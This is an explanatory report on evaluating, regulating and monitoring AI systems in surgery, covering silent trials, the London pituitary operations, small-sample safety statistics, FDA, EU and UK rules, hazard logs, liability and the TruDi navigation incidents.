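Many silent trials measure too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer compared the system's output with what clinicians found at the time, and how people would use the system received less attention. No formal guidelines exist, but an international project, CANAIRI, is writing some, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The project's lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI.

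For a finishing-time forecast, the system should save what it would have displayed when someone would have acted, such as the first time it predicts 25 minutes. A person who cannot see the forecasts then records when the operation ended. The hospital should count failed starts and gaps as results, since omitting them would make the system look more dependable than it is. If the system starts correctly in 59 consecutive operations, the hospital can be 95% confident that its failure rate at startup is below 5%. About 60 operations would also be enough to repeat the earlier coverage test on live data.

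Results should also be broken down by date, because a single average could hide the fact that a model worked well in January and poorly in June. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a model's performance month by month over six months and 1,052 admissions, during which its predictions of how long children would stay in hospital were hidden.

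Before anyone sees the output, the hospital should also test the system on bad input. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for documented stress tests at this point, with images distorted by metal implants or showing anatomy unlike the training data. In theatre, the equivalents would be smoke, heavy bleeding and a lost camera view.

A silent trial is also the last chance to measure a forecast's accuracy before the forecast can influence the operation. But the trial cannot show how staff will respond, so simulation comes before it and a cautious live display comes after it.

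### The first London operations

The London team began with recordings and still images, then moved to simulated surgery, where the overlay improved technique but raised workload. The first live operation took place in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind*.

Accounts of what followed give different numbers of successful operations. A June 2026 preprint, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports that the system worked in operations on four of six patients and failed before surgery in the other two because of the same restart fault. In September, The Pituitary Foundation, a patient charity, published an article describing "the first six operations in which the system was successfully used". The article, co-written by Hani Marcus, the neurosurgeon who led the work, does not mention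 the failures.

The fuller paper by Khan, Mao and colleagues reports eight cases, of which six went ahead with the system and two had the fault. The accounts most likely differ because the team added two successful operations after the preprint's count. The system therefore worked in six of eight attempts, but someone who read only the charity's article could think it worked in six out of six.

All the accounts report no complications related to the AI. The evidence on distraction is stronger than staff opinion alone, because the researchers observed the operations and had blinded reviewers examine recordings of the surgery and the room. The charity's article adds that hormone results and length of stay were broadly similar to those of earlier patients, and that the study was not designed to show fewer complications.

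The operations are harder to assign to a stage. The preprint calls the system an educational aid on a secondary monitor, which suggests a display for people who were not operating. But the charity's article says the display was off by default and the surgeon switched it on with a pedal. University College London's announcement, reposted by Human Progress, describes the AI as supporting "a neurosurgeon in real time". A hospital should classify a trial by who can see the output and act on it. By that test, the London team had already reached the fifth stage, although the separate monitor and the pedal limited the risk.

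The system also changed between operations. The researchers added outlines of the carotid arteries, trained the model on more data and upgraded the hardware's built-in software. IDEAL and DECIDE-AI both allow such changes in early studies if the researchers report them. But because the six operations tested more than one version of the system, they are weaker evidence about the final version than six operations with that version would be.

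News coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. *AI guides live brain surgery in the UK to save patient's sight* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) reported that AI had guided an operation that saved the first patient's sight. The charity brainstrust pointed out that a single successful case cannot show that the AI caused the outcome. Surgeons remove such tumours without AI, and nobody knows how this operation would have gone with the display off.

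### The registered trial with tablets for trainees and nurses

In the London trial (NCT07568366), trainees and nurses would see the current phase of the operation on tablets, but the lead surgeon would not. This design is closer to a theatre forecast than the first operations were. According to Syfrah's copy of the registry entry, about six cases are planned at IDEAL stage 1 and then 20 to 30 at stage 2a, with no comparison group.

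The main outcome is feasibility, which the researchers will judge from observation, questionnaires and interviews. For safety, they will record whether the system distracts the surgeon or disrupts the team, and measure the output's accuracy, volatility (how much it jumps about) and delay. They will also assess what trainees learn and follow surgical outcomes for about a year.

The copies of the trial's registry entry on Syfrah and in Patient.info's *AI in Endoscopic Transsphenoidal Surgery* list it as not yet recruiting, with an estimated start of 1 June 2026. Syfrah's copy dates from 5 May. But the first operation took place in May, and the June preprint describes a six-patient first stage at the same hospital that closely matches the registered one. Either the entry was out of date or the published operations were formally separate from the registered trial. Anyone relying on the trial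 should check the current entry on ClinicalTrials.gov, including whether it still describes a display that the lead surgeon does not see.

Patient.info's summary tells patients that taking part carries no known risk because the AI only observes. That would be reasonable if nobody acted on the tablet's display, but the trial also aims to help nurses prepare for the next step. A nurse who prepares the wrong equipment because of the display has changed the operation, if only slightly. The researchers should therefore count what nurses fetch and open because of the display. The listed outcomes include team disruption, which might capture some of this.

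Even a good result would leave the main question about forecasts open, because the tablets will show the current phase and the nurse will work out what comes next. An earlier study at the same hospital came closer to forecasting. The Health Research Authority's *AI in endoscopic transsphenoidal surgery* describes a plan, approved by an ethics committee in 2021, to give surgeons and scrub staff separate screens showing the steps and equipment for each case. The screens would change according to which step the system recognised. One secondary aim was to train a model to predict the likely course of the operation.

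### A live test in gallbladder surgery that nobody acted on

An earlier evaluation in Strasbourg was more cautious. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Assistance for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mascagni, Alapatt and colleagues, 2022) describes running several models during three gallbladder removals by four surgeons in November 2021. The models recognised phases, instruments and anatomy, and assessed whether the surgeon had a safe view before cutting. They used a secondary video signal, and the surgeons did not see the results. Nothing malfunctioned, and all three patients went home the same day without complications.

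The researchers called this an early-stage clinical evaluation and reported it according to DECIDE-AI. But that guideline defines a live evaluation as one in which the supported decisions directly affect patient care, so the Strasbourg study was a short silent trial. It showed that the models could run together at about 60 frames a second on equipment in theatre. The researchers judged the predictions to be high-quality from looking at the video, and gave no accuracy figures.

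The patients' good recovery is not evidence for the AI either, because the AI could not have affected them. In London the surgeon could see the AI's output, so the absence of complications there is evidence of safety, but it is very weak evidence because there were only six operations.

### How little a small series can prove

Suppose a complication occurs in a share p of operations. The chance of seeing none in n operations is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

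(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which means p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After six clean operations in a row, p, the upper limit on the true rate, is 39%. At any higher rate, a run of six clean operations would happen less than one time in 20.

| Operations without an event | Highest compatible rate (95% one-sided bound) |
|---|---|
| 3, as in Strasbourg | 63% |
| 6, as in London | 39% |
| 30, the registered trial's target | 10% |
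| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

There are good reasons to think the London display harms far fewer than four patients in ten, such as the separate monitor and the surgeon's control over it, but they come from the design, not from the six operations. The calculation also assumes that the operations were alike. If only three of them had used the final version, the bound for that version would be 63%.

Waiting for a long clean record is impractical in a rare operation. Most surgeons perform 10 to 20 pituitary operations a year, according to The Pituitary Foundation, so a surgeon who performs 20 would need about 15 years to reach 299 operations. A clean record also cannot show that a system makes surgery safer. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to reliably detect a rise in complications from 1% to 2%.

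Small series are much better at finding common faults. A fault that affects a quarter of operations has a 90% chance of appearing at least once in eight. The London team found the restart fault this way, but two failures in eight cases are compatible with a true failure rate from about 3% to 65%. Both failures happened on the same day, so they are one piece of evidence. Six to 30 operations are enough to find out whether a display starts reliably and whether staff can work around it, but far too few to rule out rare harm.

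### The comparative trial

Developers should stop changing the system before a comparative trial starts. Vasey and colleagues note that changes during such a trial make its results hard to interpret unless they were planned in the protocol.

A hospital could test a finishing-time prompt by showing it to coordinators on randomly chosen days. Randomly choosing individual operations would work less well, because a late finish in the morning delays every patient after it. If idle time between operations typically varies by 20 minutes either side of its average, detecting a five-minute reduction takes about 250 gaps between operations in each group, or somewhat more because gaps on the same day tend to be similar. A busy hospital could collect that many in a few months. The trial should also measure how long patients wait, because calling everyone an hour early would reduce idle time without any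 forecast.

A trial for anaesthetists has to measure what happens to patients, as the trials of blood-pressure warnings showed, and will usually be larger.

Few products reach this stage. HealthDay (2026) reports an analysis of 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness. A hospital that buys a theatre forecast should therefore expect to run the comparison itself or with other hospitals.

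## Approval, the safety case and legal responsibility

A forecast of when an operation will finish can be a medical device or ordinary planning software, depending on what its supplier sells it for. If it is a device, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and works as described. In either case, the hospital is responsible for how it introduces the forecast, and the clinician who acts on it is responsible for the patient's care. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all changed their rules or began reviewing them in 2026.

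### United States: four tests for decision support

US law exempts some clinical decision support from the rules for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it reissued on 29 January. To be exempt, software must pass all four of these tests:

1. It does not analyse medical images, laboratory test signals, or signals and patterns from equipment that measures the body.
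2. It works from medical information of the kind clinicians discuss with each other, such as a single test result, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives health professionals options or recommendations, and does not direct what they do.
4. It lets them review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Forecasts from surgical video fail the first test, because FDA counts any image acquired for a medical purpose as a medical image. Blood-pressure warnings that analyse the pressure wave fail it too. A single blood-pressure reading counts as medical information, but a series of readings can count as a pattern. In one of FDA's examples, software that looks for signs of deterioration in hourly pulse and oxygen readings is a device. A model that predicts how long an operation will last from vital signs recorded throughout it would probably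 fail for the same reason if its output guided treatment.

Pictures from a camera on the theatre wall count as medical images if software analyses them for a medical purpose. The data that Guédon and colleagues used are a less clear case, because they are measurements of the electrical current a surgical device draws, not of the patient's body.

Even a forecast from that current would probably fail the fourth test if staff used it for urgent decisions. FDA considers that a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. For example, software that predicts death during an operation from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care, remains a device.

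According to the National Law Review, FDA's 2026 revision removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third test, but left it in at least one place. The 29 January version deleted a leftover reference, but several examples still describe urgent software as failing "Criterion 3 or 4". The inconsistency hardly matters for a theatre forecast, because the fourth test still rules out urgent decisions and failing one test is enough.

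### Updates that the regulator agrees to in advance

Developers often want to retrain a model after it goes on sale, but a significant change to a device would normally need a new submission to FDA. A manufacturer can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its original application, as Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues explain in *Risk and Liability in the Deployment of AI Systems for Surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES). Once FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without a new submission for each one.

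FDA expects the plan to have three parts: the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For a finishing-time forecast, the first part might allow retraining on recordings from more hospitals. The second would specify the test recordings and the pass marks, such as a minimum coverage for the 90% range in every phase. The plan could not allow a forecast meant to prompt a call to the holding area to become a guide to drug doses, because that would be a new intended use.

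After an update under such a plan, the hospital's own test results still describe the old version. A model that improves on average can still get worse for one hospital's surgeons. The contract should therefore require notice before each update and let the hospital delay it until staff have run their stored recordings through the new version. The display or its log should also show which version made each forecast.

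The rules on changing AI systems after approval are less settled in Europe. The EU's AI Act allows systems that continue to learn in use to change in ways the provider specified at the first assessment. The UK's medicines and devices regulator (the MHRA) runs a programme, AI Airlock, to find out where its rules do not fit AI products. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) lists clear guidance on change control plans among the programme's recommendations.

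### European Union: two laws and a date in 2028

Software whose forecasts inform treatment falls under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before they go on sale. The AI Act adds further duties for "high-risk" systems. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, these include AI systems that are medical devices or safety components of them, provided the device needs an independent assessment. A device in the lowest class, which the manufacturer can certify alone, would therefore normally fall outside this category.

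The high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that postponed these duties, also sets an earlier date of 2 December 2027 for uses listed separately in the Act, such as recruitment.

Human oversight, covered by Article 14, is the most relevant of these duties to a theatre forecast, and the amendment did not change the article's wording. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. A hospital would be unlikely to meet that duty if it made the surgeon responsible for overseeing a forecast shown on a tablet that only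 the nurses see.

If a supplier puts a model of its system on the market before August 2028, the European Union's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital should ask the supplier in writing whether it treats the hospital as a public authority, and can write the requirements of Article 14 into its contract now.

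The duties themselves may also change. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the overlapping parts of the AI Act. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's own duty would remain.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed taking medical devices out of most of the AI Act, but the Council and Parliament rejected the plan in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Manufacturers had asked for a single route to approval under device law, and MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) expresses their disappointment. Campaigners opposed the plan, and Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that it would have left devices with the label "high-risk" but no meaningful high-risk duties.

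The dispute has moved to a reform of device law. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted to remove requirements that appear in both laws, as Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports. Its members also want hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. These changes are not yet law. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow.

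### United Kingdom: device rules and NHS safety standards

In Great Britain, AI with a medical purpose falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* describes intended purpose as a core principle of those rules.

Registration as a device may involve less checking than a buyer expects. Manufacturers can self-declare that a product belongs to Class I, the lowest-risk class. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has found that many AI products are registered this way, leaving their risks and benefits poorly understood. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current rules are sufficient. The Commission's final report, published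 on 10 September 2026, suggests that some of the self-declared products may need more oversight before use, according to HTN, but its recommendations are advice to the government.

Some manufacturers share the concern. The trade association ABHI told the MHRA that enforcement has been especially hard to see in the self-declared class. It also argued that device enforcement is designed for tangible failures, whereas software does harm indirectly, through misleading outputs or users who trust it too much. A hospital should therefore ask which class the forecast is in and whether anyone outside the company has assessed it. The same questions will matter for imports, because the MHRA (2025) has confirmed that it plans to accept some approvals from the United States, Canada and Australia.

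The NHS in England has two further standards that cover health IT generally, described in NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Under DCB0129, the manufacturer manages clinical risk during development, keeps the safety documents and appoints a clinical safety officer. Under DCB0160, the hospital assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting and must check that the manufacturer has complied with DCB0129.

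It is unclear how binding the standards are. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the law requires compliance. But according to the review, NHS bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. This is a weaker duty, since a body that has considered a standard may depart from it for good reason. Parliament has since made it possible to require full compliance, including from IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers. In practice, a hospital should treat both standards as compulsory, because NHS England tells hospitals not to adopt technology that does not meet them.

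NHS England is revising the standards. In 11 focus groups held in 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers supported compulsory standards but said current checks on compliance were too weak. They also said the standards lacked rules on AI and needed more guidance on resources. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026, and NHS England will publish its response to it before changing the standards.

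### A forecast sold only for planning

Whether device law applies to software depends on the software's intended purpose, so a supplier may be able to keep a finishing-time forecast outside that law by selling it only for managing the operating list. Similarly, the FDA does not count software as a device if it analyses images of the retina to control access to a building. US law also exempts software for hospital administration, such as appointment scheduling. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to a forecast from surgical video.

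| | Sold for planning the list | Sold for timing a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably not a device | Device |
| European Union | Probably not a device, but staff still need some AI training | Device, with high-risk AI duties from August 2028 |
| Great Britain | Probably not a device | Device |
| NHS in England | DCB0129 and DCB0160 may still apply | DCB0129 and DCB0160 apply |

The EU training duty already applies to AI systems of every risk level. The July amendment softened it, so a hospital must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI but does not have to guarantee any particular level.

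Regulators judge a product's purpose mainly from the supplier's label, instructions and advertising, so a planning board does not become a medical device when an anaesthetist skips a dose because of what it shows. But the patient's treatment then depends on a forecast that nobody has assessed for that use. The FDA regulates products and generally leaves medical practice to doctors, so it is unlikely to intervene. The hospital has to fill this "oversight gap", a Brookings Institution term that Hashimoto and colleagues cite for tools that regulators do not cover.

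The hospital takes on more responsibility if it makes the clinical use official. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. Since the July amendment, the original provider must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that the system was not to become high-risk. A hospital that wrote a planning tool into its anaesthetic protocol could therefore take on the provider's duties in a case where the original provider would not have to help.

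Calling a forecast a "planning" tool gives its supplier less protection if the forecast is part of a device, such as an anaesthetic monitor. The European Union now excludes AI used solely for "service efficiency" from the definition of a safety component, but not if its failure would endanger health. A countdown on the anaesthetist's monitor could well fall under that exception.

A hospital that buys a planning forecast should ask anaesthetists and nurses after a few weeks what they use it for. If they use it to guide treatment, the hospital can move the display where they can't see it, or treat it as clinical decision support and require the approval and evidence for that use. Leaving the display in place with a notice saying "not for clinical use" would be the worst choice, because the hospital would have done almost nothing about a risk it knew about.

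### One hazard from cause to owner

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and place. It is based on a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong and what the manufacturer or hospital has done about it. One entry might be that the system predicts too early a finish, for example by showing 10 minutes left when 25 remain, and the team reverses the muscle relaxant or releases staff too soon.

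The safety case report for the NHS's *Core Information Standard* contains a matrix that combines likelihood and severity into a score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the highest risk. These are the parts that matter here:

| Likelihood | Meaning | Score if severity is "considerable" | Score if severity is "major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Possible | 3 | 3 |
| Low | Could occur, but usually will not | 2 | 3 |
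| Very low | Negligible or nearly so | 2 | 2 |

The hazard can harm the patient in two ways, which need separate entries because their severity and controls differ. The ratings below are illustrative, and a hospital's clinical safety officer would have to justify each one.

| | Relaxant reversed too soon | Staff released too soon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Bleeding or an added step after the forecast, a range that is too narrow, or a countdown that continues without video | The same |
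| Effect | Patient moves while the surgeon is working | Nurse is in another theatre when the team needs help |
| Severity | Major: one patient could die or suffer permanent harm | Considerable: one patient could suffer serious but temporary harm |
| Likelihood before controls | Medium | Medium |
| Score before controls | 3 | 3 |
| Controls | Anaesthetist's screen does not show the forecast, and the surgeon confirms that relaxation is no longer needed | Surgeon agrees before anyone leaves, and the nurse can return within two minutes |
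| Evidence | Simulation with wrong forecasts, audit of confirmations | Coverage in local recordings, timed practice calls |
| Likelihood after controls | Very low | Low |
| Remaining score | 2 | 2 |
| Owner | Lead anaesthetist | Theatre manager |

For the relaxant, reducing the likelihood from medium to low would leave the score at 3. The hospital has to show that harm is nearly impossible, and it cannot do so by counting safe operations, since even 60 without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of 5%. Removing the forecast from the decision is more convincing, so the first control keeps it off the anaesthetist's screen. Someone may still read the forecast aloud, so the second control is also needed.

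The manufacturer is responsible for two of the causes: the narrow range and the countdown that continues without video. It should correct them in the design and report the test results in its own safety case. NHS hazard logs also record which risks the manufacturer passes on to the hospital. If the manufacturer lists "user training" as a control, that control is not in place until the hospital has trained its staff, including those who join later or work only at night.

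### Why "the clinician will check" is a weak control

Hazard logs for decision support can easily end by stating that a clinician will check the output. In the earlier example of an overconfident model, 250 operations in 1,000 run more than ten minutes past the forecast. About 40 of these errors would go undetected if anaesthetists missed them as often as the intensive-care doctors in the earlier experiments did, and about 150 if they missed them as often as the surgeons did. A hospital that relies on clinicians' checks does not know which figure is closer for timing forecasts.

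The check is also not independent of the fault, because someone who has just read "10 minutes" on the display may judge the operation to be nearly over as a result. By contrast, the surgeon's confirmation that relaxation is no longer needed does not depend on anyone noticing that the forecast is wrong. The team follows the same rule whether the forecast is right or wrong, and the hospital can count how often people forget it. If they forgot in one operation in 20, 12 or 13 of the 250 wrong forecasts would get past this check.

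For urgent decisions, the FDA treats lack of time to review a recommendation as a reason to regulate the software. EU device law requires manufacturers to reduce risk first through design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings and training. A clinician's check belongs in the log as a last layer of protection, with evidence of how often it works for that forecast.

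### Liability for following or overriding the AI

Courts have decided few cases about AI in surgery, so most of what is known comes from general malpractice law. Hashimoto and colleagues describe how that law might apply in the United States. The group includes surgeons and a law lecturer. Hashimoto consults for the device company Medtronic and is co-inventor on a patent for analysing surgical video.

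A surgeon who follows a wrong recommendation can be negligent if a reasonably careful surgeon would have recognised the error. Courts have been reluctant to let doctors blame a tool, and have held them liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. In interview studies that Hashimoto and colleagues cite, surgeons generally saw themselves as ultimately responsible for the patient, although they thought that AI complicates the law.

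Overriding the AI does not guarantee a doctor protection either. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey in which members of the public judged doctors after a bad outcome. Doctors who had rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame. The survey measured opinion, which might influence a jury but does not determine the legal standard.

In a case involving a forecast of when an operation would finish, a court would probably ask what a competent anaesthetist would have done without it. If the usual practice is to watch the operation and ask the surgeon, the forecast is a poor defence for reversing the muscle relaxant early. An anaesthetist who followed that practice and ignored the forecast should be in a stronger position, even if the forecast turned out to be right. Either anaesthetist would benefit from a record of what the screen showed and why they acted as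 they did.

Manufacturers can be liable for a defective design, poor testing or failure to warn about known limits. Hospitals can be negligent if they use a system not approved for the clinical context, skip necessary updates or keep using a system that performs badly. Contracts can shift some of this risk through disclaimers and indemnities (promises to cover the other side's losses). A hospital's lawyers should therefore read the supplier's disclaimer alongside the hazard log. The two documents conflict if the disclaimer excludes liability for clinical use but the log lists an anaesthetist as a user.

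An injury may also result from several failures at once, for example when a model was poorly tested, the hospital did not monitor it and the surgeon trusted it. Hashimoto and colleagues want each hospital to have a committee that reviews AI systems and audits them regularly. They acknowledge that many hospitals lack the money and technical staff to do this alone, and suggest sharing the work with specialty societies and insurers.

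They also recommend formal certification for clinicians who use particular AI tools. This would give hospitals a clear standard of competence but create a new legal risk. If a surgeon does not disclose a lack of certification and the patient is harmed, the nondisclosure could count as a failure of informed consent, even if the operation met the usual standard. For theatre forecasts, certification would also have to cover the nurses and anaesthetists who act on them.

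### What to tell patients

Hashimoto and colleagues advise surgeons to explain what the AI does, how it might fail and who can override it. Patients should also hear about the surgeon's experience with the system and what would happen without it. This is sensible for a system that influences where the surgeon cuts or which drugs the patient receives. For a forecast that only helps staff to call the next patient, the full discussion could take time from risks that matter far more to the person having the operation. A short statement would be enough:

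> A computer estimates when your operation will finish, so that we can get the next patient ready. It is sometimes wrong. Your anaesthetist does not use it to decide on your drugs. You can ask us to leave it off.

The third sentence must be true in practice. If anaesthetists do use the forecast, patients need to know that and how they would be protected if it were wrong.

A patient's permission to use the system during an operation does not cover reuse of the recording to train future models. If a hospital relies on consent for that reuse, EU data protection law requires explicit consent. US privacy law does not restrict the sharing of health data stripped of identifying details, but Hashimoto and colleagues warn that combining data sets may make it possible to identify patients. The hospital should therefore ask about reuse separately and make clear that refusing will not affect the patient's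 operation.

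## Monitoring after introduction and learning from incidents

The evidence in a safety case applies to one version of a system, used by particular people with particular equipment. All of these change once the system is in routine use. A hospital that keeps no record of its forecasts may not notice when they get worse, because the effects of worse forecasts look like ordinary delays.

### What to record

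The log should include every operation in which staff used the system or tried to. Software should fill in most of it, since nobody in theatre has time for a form. For one gallbladder removal it might contain:

| Record | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 10:42, "25 minutes left", 90% range 14 to 41 | Check error and coverage |
| Version and equipment | Model 3.2, camera B | Trace a fault to a change |
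| Who saw it | Nurse anaesthetist, on request | Leave out forecasts that nobody looked at |
| Action | Phoned the holding area at 10:44 | Find forecasts that affected care |
| Override | None | See whether staff reject the wrong forecasts |
| Outcome | Last stitch at 11:21 | Compare with the forecast |
| Faults | No output for 3 minutes | Measure reliability |
| Near miss | None | Find errors before they cause harm |

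The operation in this example had 39 minutes left, not 25, but 39 was still within the stated range. A near miss would be an error that someone caught, or that did no harm only by luck. For example, a nurse might set off to fetch a stapler and turn back when the surgeon asks for clips.

The number of overrides can fall because forecasts improve or because staff stop checking them, so the hospital should count overrides separately for forecasts that proved right and those that proved wrong. If staff overrode 60% of the wrong forecasts in January and 30% in June, they are probably checking less.

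It also helps to hide the display in one in ten operations, chosen at random, while the system keeps running, because the hospital can then measure how accurate the forecasts are when they cannot influence the team.

### Signals of decline and limits for action

The pattern of errors often points to the cause.

| What changed | Likely pattern in the log |
|---|---|
| Camera or video settings | Errors or gaps rise for every surgeon in the affected theatres from one date |
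| Surgeon | Errors rise in one surgeon's operations only |
| Technique or instruments | Errors cluster in one phase, or the system never predicts a new instrument |
| Software | Errors change with the version, even on the same stored recordings |
| Staff habits | Accuracy is steady, but staff accept more wrong forecasts or ignore more right ones |

Comparing the model with a simple rule, such as subtracting the elapsed time from the operation's usual length, helps to show whether the model has got worse or the operations have become harder to predict. Suppose the model's average error rises from 8 to 12 minutes. If the rule's error has also risen, from 11 to 15, the operations have probably become less predictable. If the rule's error is still 11, the fault is more likely to be in the model or its video, and staff would now do better with the rule.

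The hospital should set its limits before the system goes live, because nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. The limits below are untested examples for a finishing-time prompt with a 90% range.

| Measure | Review | Switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing times outside the range, in each block of 20 operations | 5 | 7 |
| The same, in a new surgeon's first 10 operations | 4 | 5, for that surgeon |
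| Advantage over the simple rule | Halved | None in two successive blocks |
| Failed starts in 20 operations | 2 | 4 |
| Countdown continues after the video stops | | Once |
| Someone acts on the forecast outside its intended use | Once | Once, if it could have harmed the patient |
| Software version that the hospital has not tested | | Once |

If the range is correct, about two in every 20 finishing times should fall outside it. Five or more will fall outside it by chance in 4% of blocks, and seven or more in 0.2%. The overconfident model in the earlier example, which missed 58% of finishing times, would have a 99% chance of reaching the switch-off limit within one block. A smaller decline takes longer to detect. If the share of misses rises from 10% to 25%, the chance of triggering a review is 59% within one block and 83% within two.

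Some reviews will be unnecessary. A hospital that performs 200 of these operations a year completes ten blocks, and has a 36% chance of at least one unnecessary review each year. That is tolerable if a review takes an hour. But a hospital that tracked ten unrelated measures this way would have the same chance of at least one unnecessary review in every block, and staff would soon stop taking reviews seriously.

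New surgeons need their own limit because the overall figures can hide a high miss rate in their operations. Suppose a new surgeon performs four of the 20 operations and the range misses half of them, while it misses the usual 10% of the others. The expected total is 3.6 misses, which is below the review limit. If the surgeon's first ten operations are counted separately, the chance of four or more misses is 83% at that miss rate, compared with 1% if the range suits the surgeon.

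For rare operations, 20 cases can take a year to collect. Hospitals that use the same version could pool their results, although each still needs to check its own equipment. After switching off a forecast's display, the hospital should keep the forecast running silently and restore the display only when the hospital has found the cause of the problem and the system has passed a new block of cases.

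### The TruDi navigation reports

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus surgery. Although it does not make forecasts, its history shows how hard it is to judge an update to an existing product without good records. TruDi had been on sale for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. One feature calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses.

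In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* stated that the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them allegedly after the system gave the surgeon a wrong instrument position.

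Two patients had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023 in which a carotid artery was allegedly damaged. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed. One plaintiff claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says no credible evidence connects the system or its AI with any injury.

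The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident twice and cannot establish blame on their own. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but nobody has published how often surgeons used the system in each period, so it is unclear whether the number of reports per operation rose. If surgeons used the system 4,000 times before the change and 50,000 times after it, both periods had one report for every 500 operations. If they used it only 10,000 times afterwards, the reporting rate rose fivefold.

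Other faults could also explain part of the rise. In November 2021, a month after publicising the AI, Acclarent recalled 1,543 suction instruments for TruDi because they were calibrated incorrectly. The notice, reproduced in RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing*, warned of possible damage to the carotid artery. Navigation systems also have ordinary alignment errors. In UTHealth Houston's *Assessment of Surgical Navigation Accuracy During Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2024), a surgeon who tested TruDi says that the error of navigation systems should ideally be below 1 mm but seems to exceed 1.5 mm in real use.

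A software update caused a further recall in September 2023. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) identifies version 2.3.1, used with two models of curette, and California's health department (CDPH) reports 141 units. According to AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0127-2024*, the screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. The stated reason for the recall does not mention AI. Because the fault arose with particular instruments, a hospital that tested the update with others could have missed it.

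The courts have not settled what role the AI played. In June 2024, before one of the patients had filed her suit, the Texas Court of Appeals blocked her request to question Acclarent under oath (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, 2024). Yeary (2024), on a law blog that favours defendants, reports that she already had evidence from her surgeon and from the company that monitored her nerves, but it was inconclusive about the cause. Acclarent had offered a sworn statement naming the AI's supplier and saying whether the FDA had approved that component, but she wanted a deposition instead. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists a further request, in January 2025, for a court to compel the surgeon to provide evidence. Both suits were still open in February 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling on the AI by early December.

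The same surgeon performed both operations and was a paid consultant to Acclarent, according to Reuters. The surgeon's lawyer said patient privacy and the litigation prevented comment. We cannot separate the effect of the device from that of the surgeon's technique or the patients' anatomy on the basis of two operations by one surgeon. The payments do not show wrongdoing, but a hospital should have incidents reviewed by someone the supplier does not pay.

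A hospital using AI forecasts in theatre needs to count operations as well as incidents, and to start counting before the software is updated. It should also avoid changing the camera and the software in the same week. The 510k Database's *K231862* shows that the FDA took 28 days to clear a later version of TruDi, in July 2023, but clearance does not involve testing the update with each hospital's equipment and staff.

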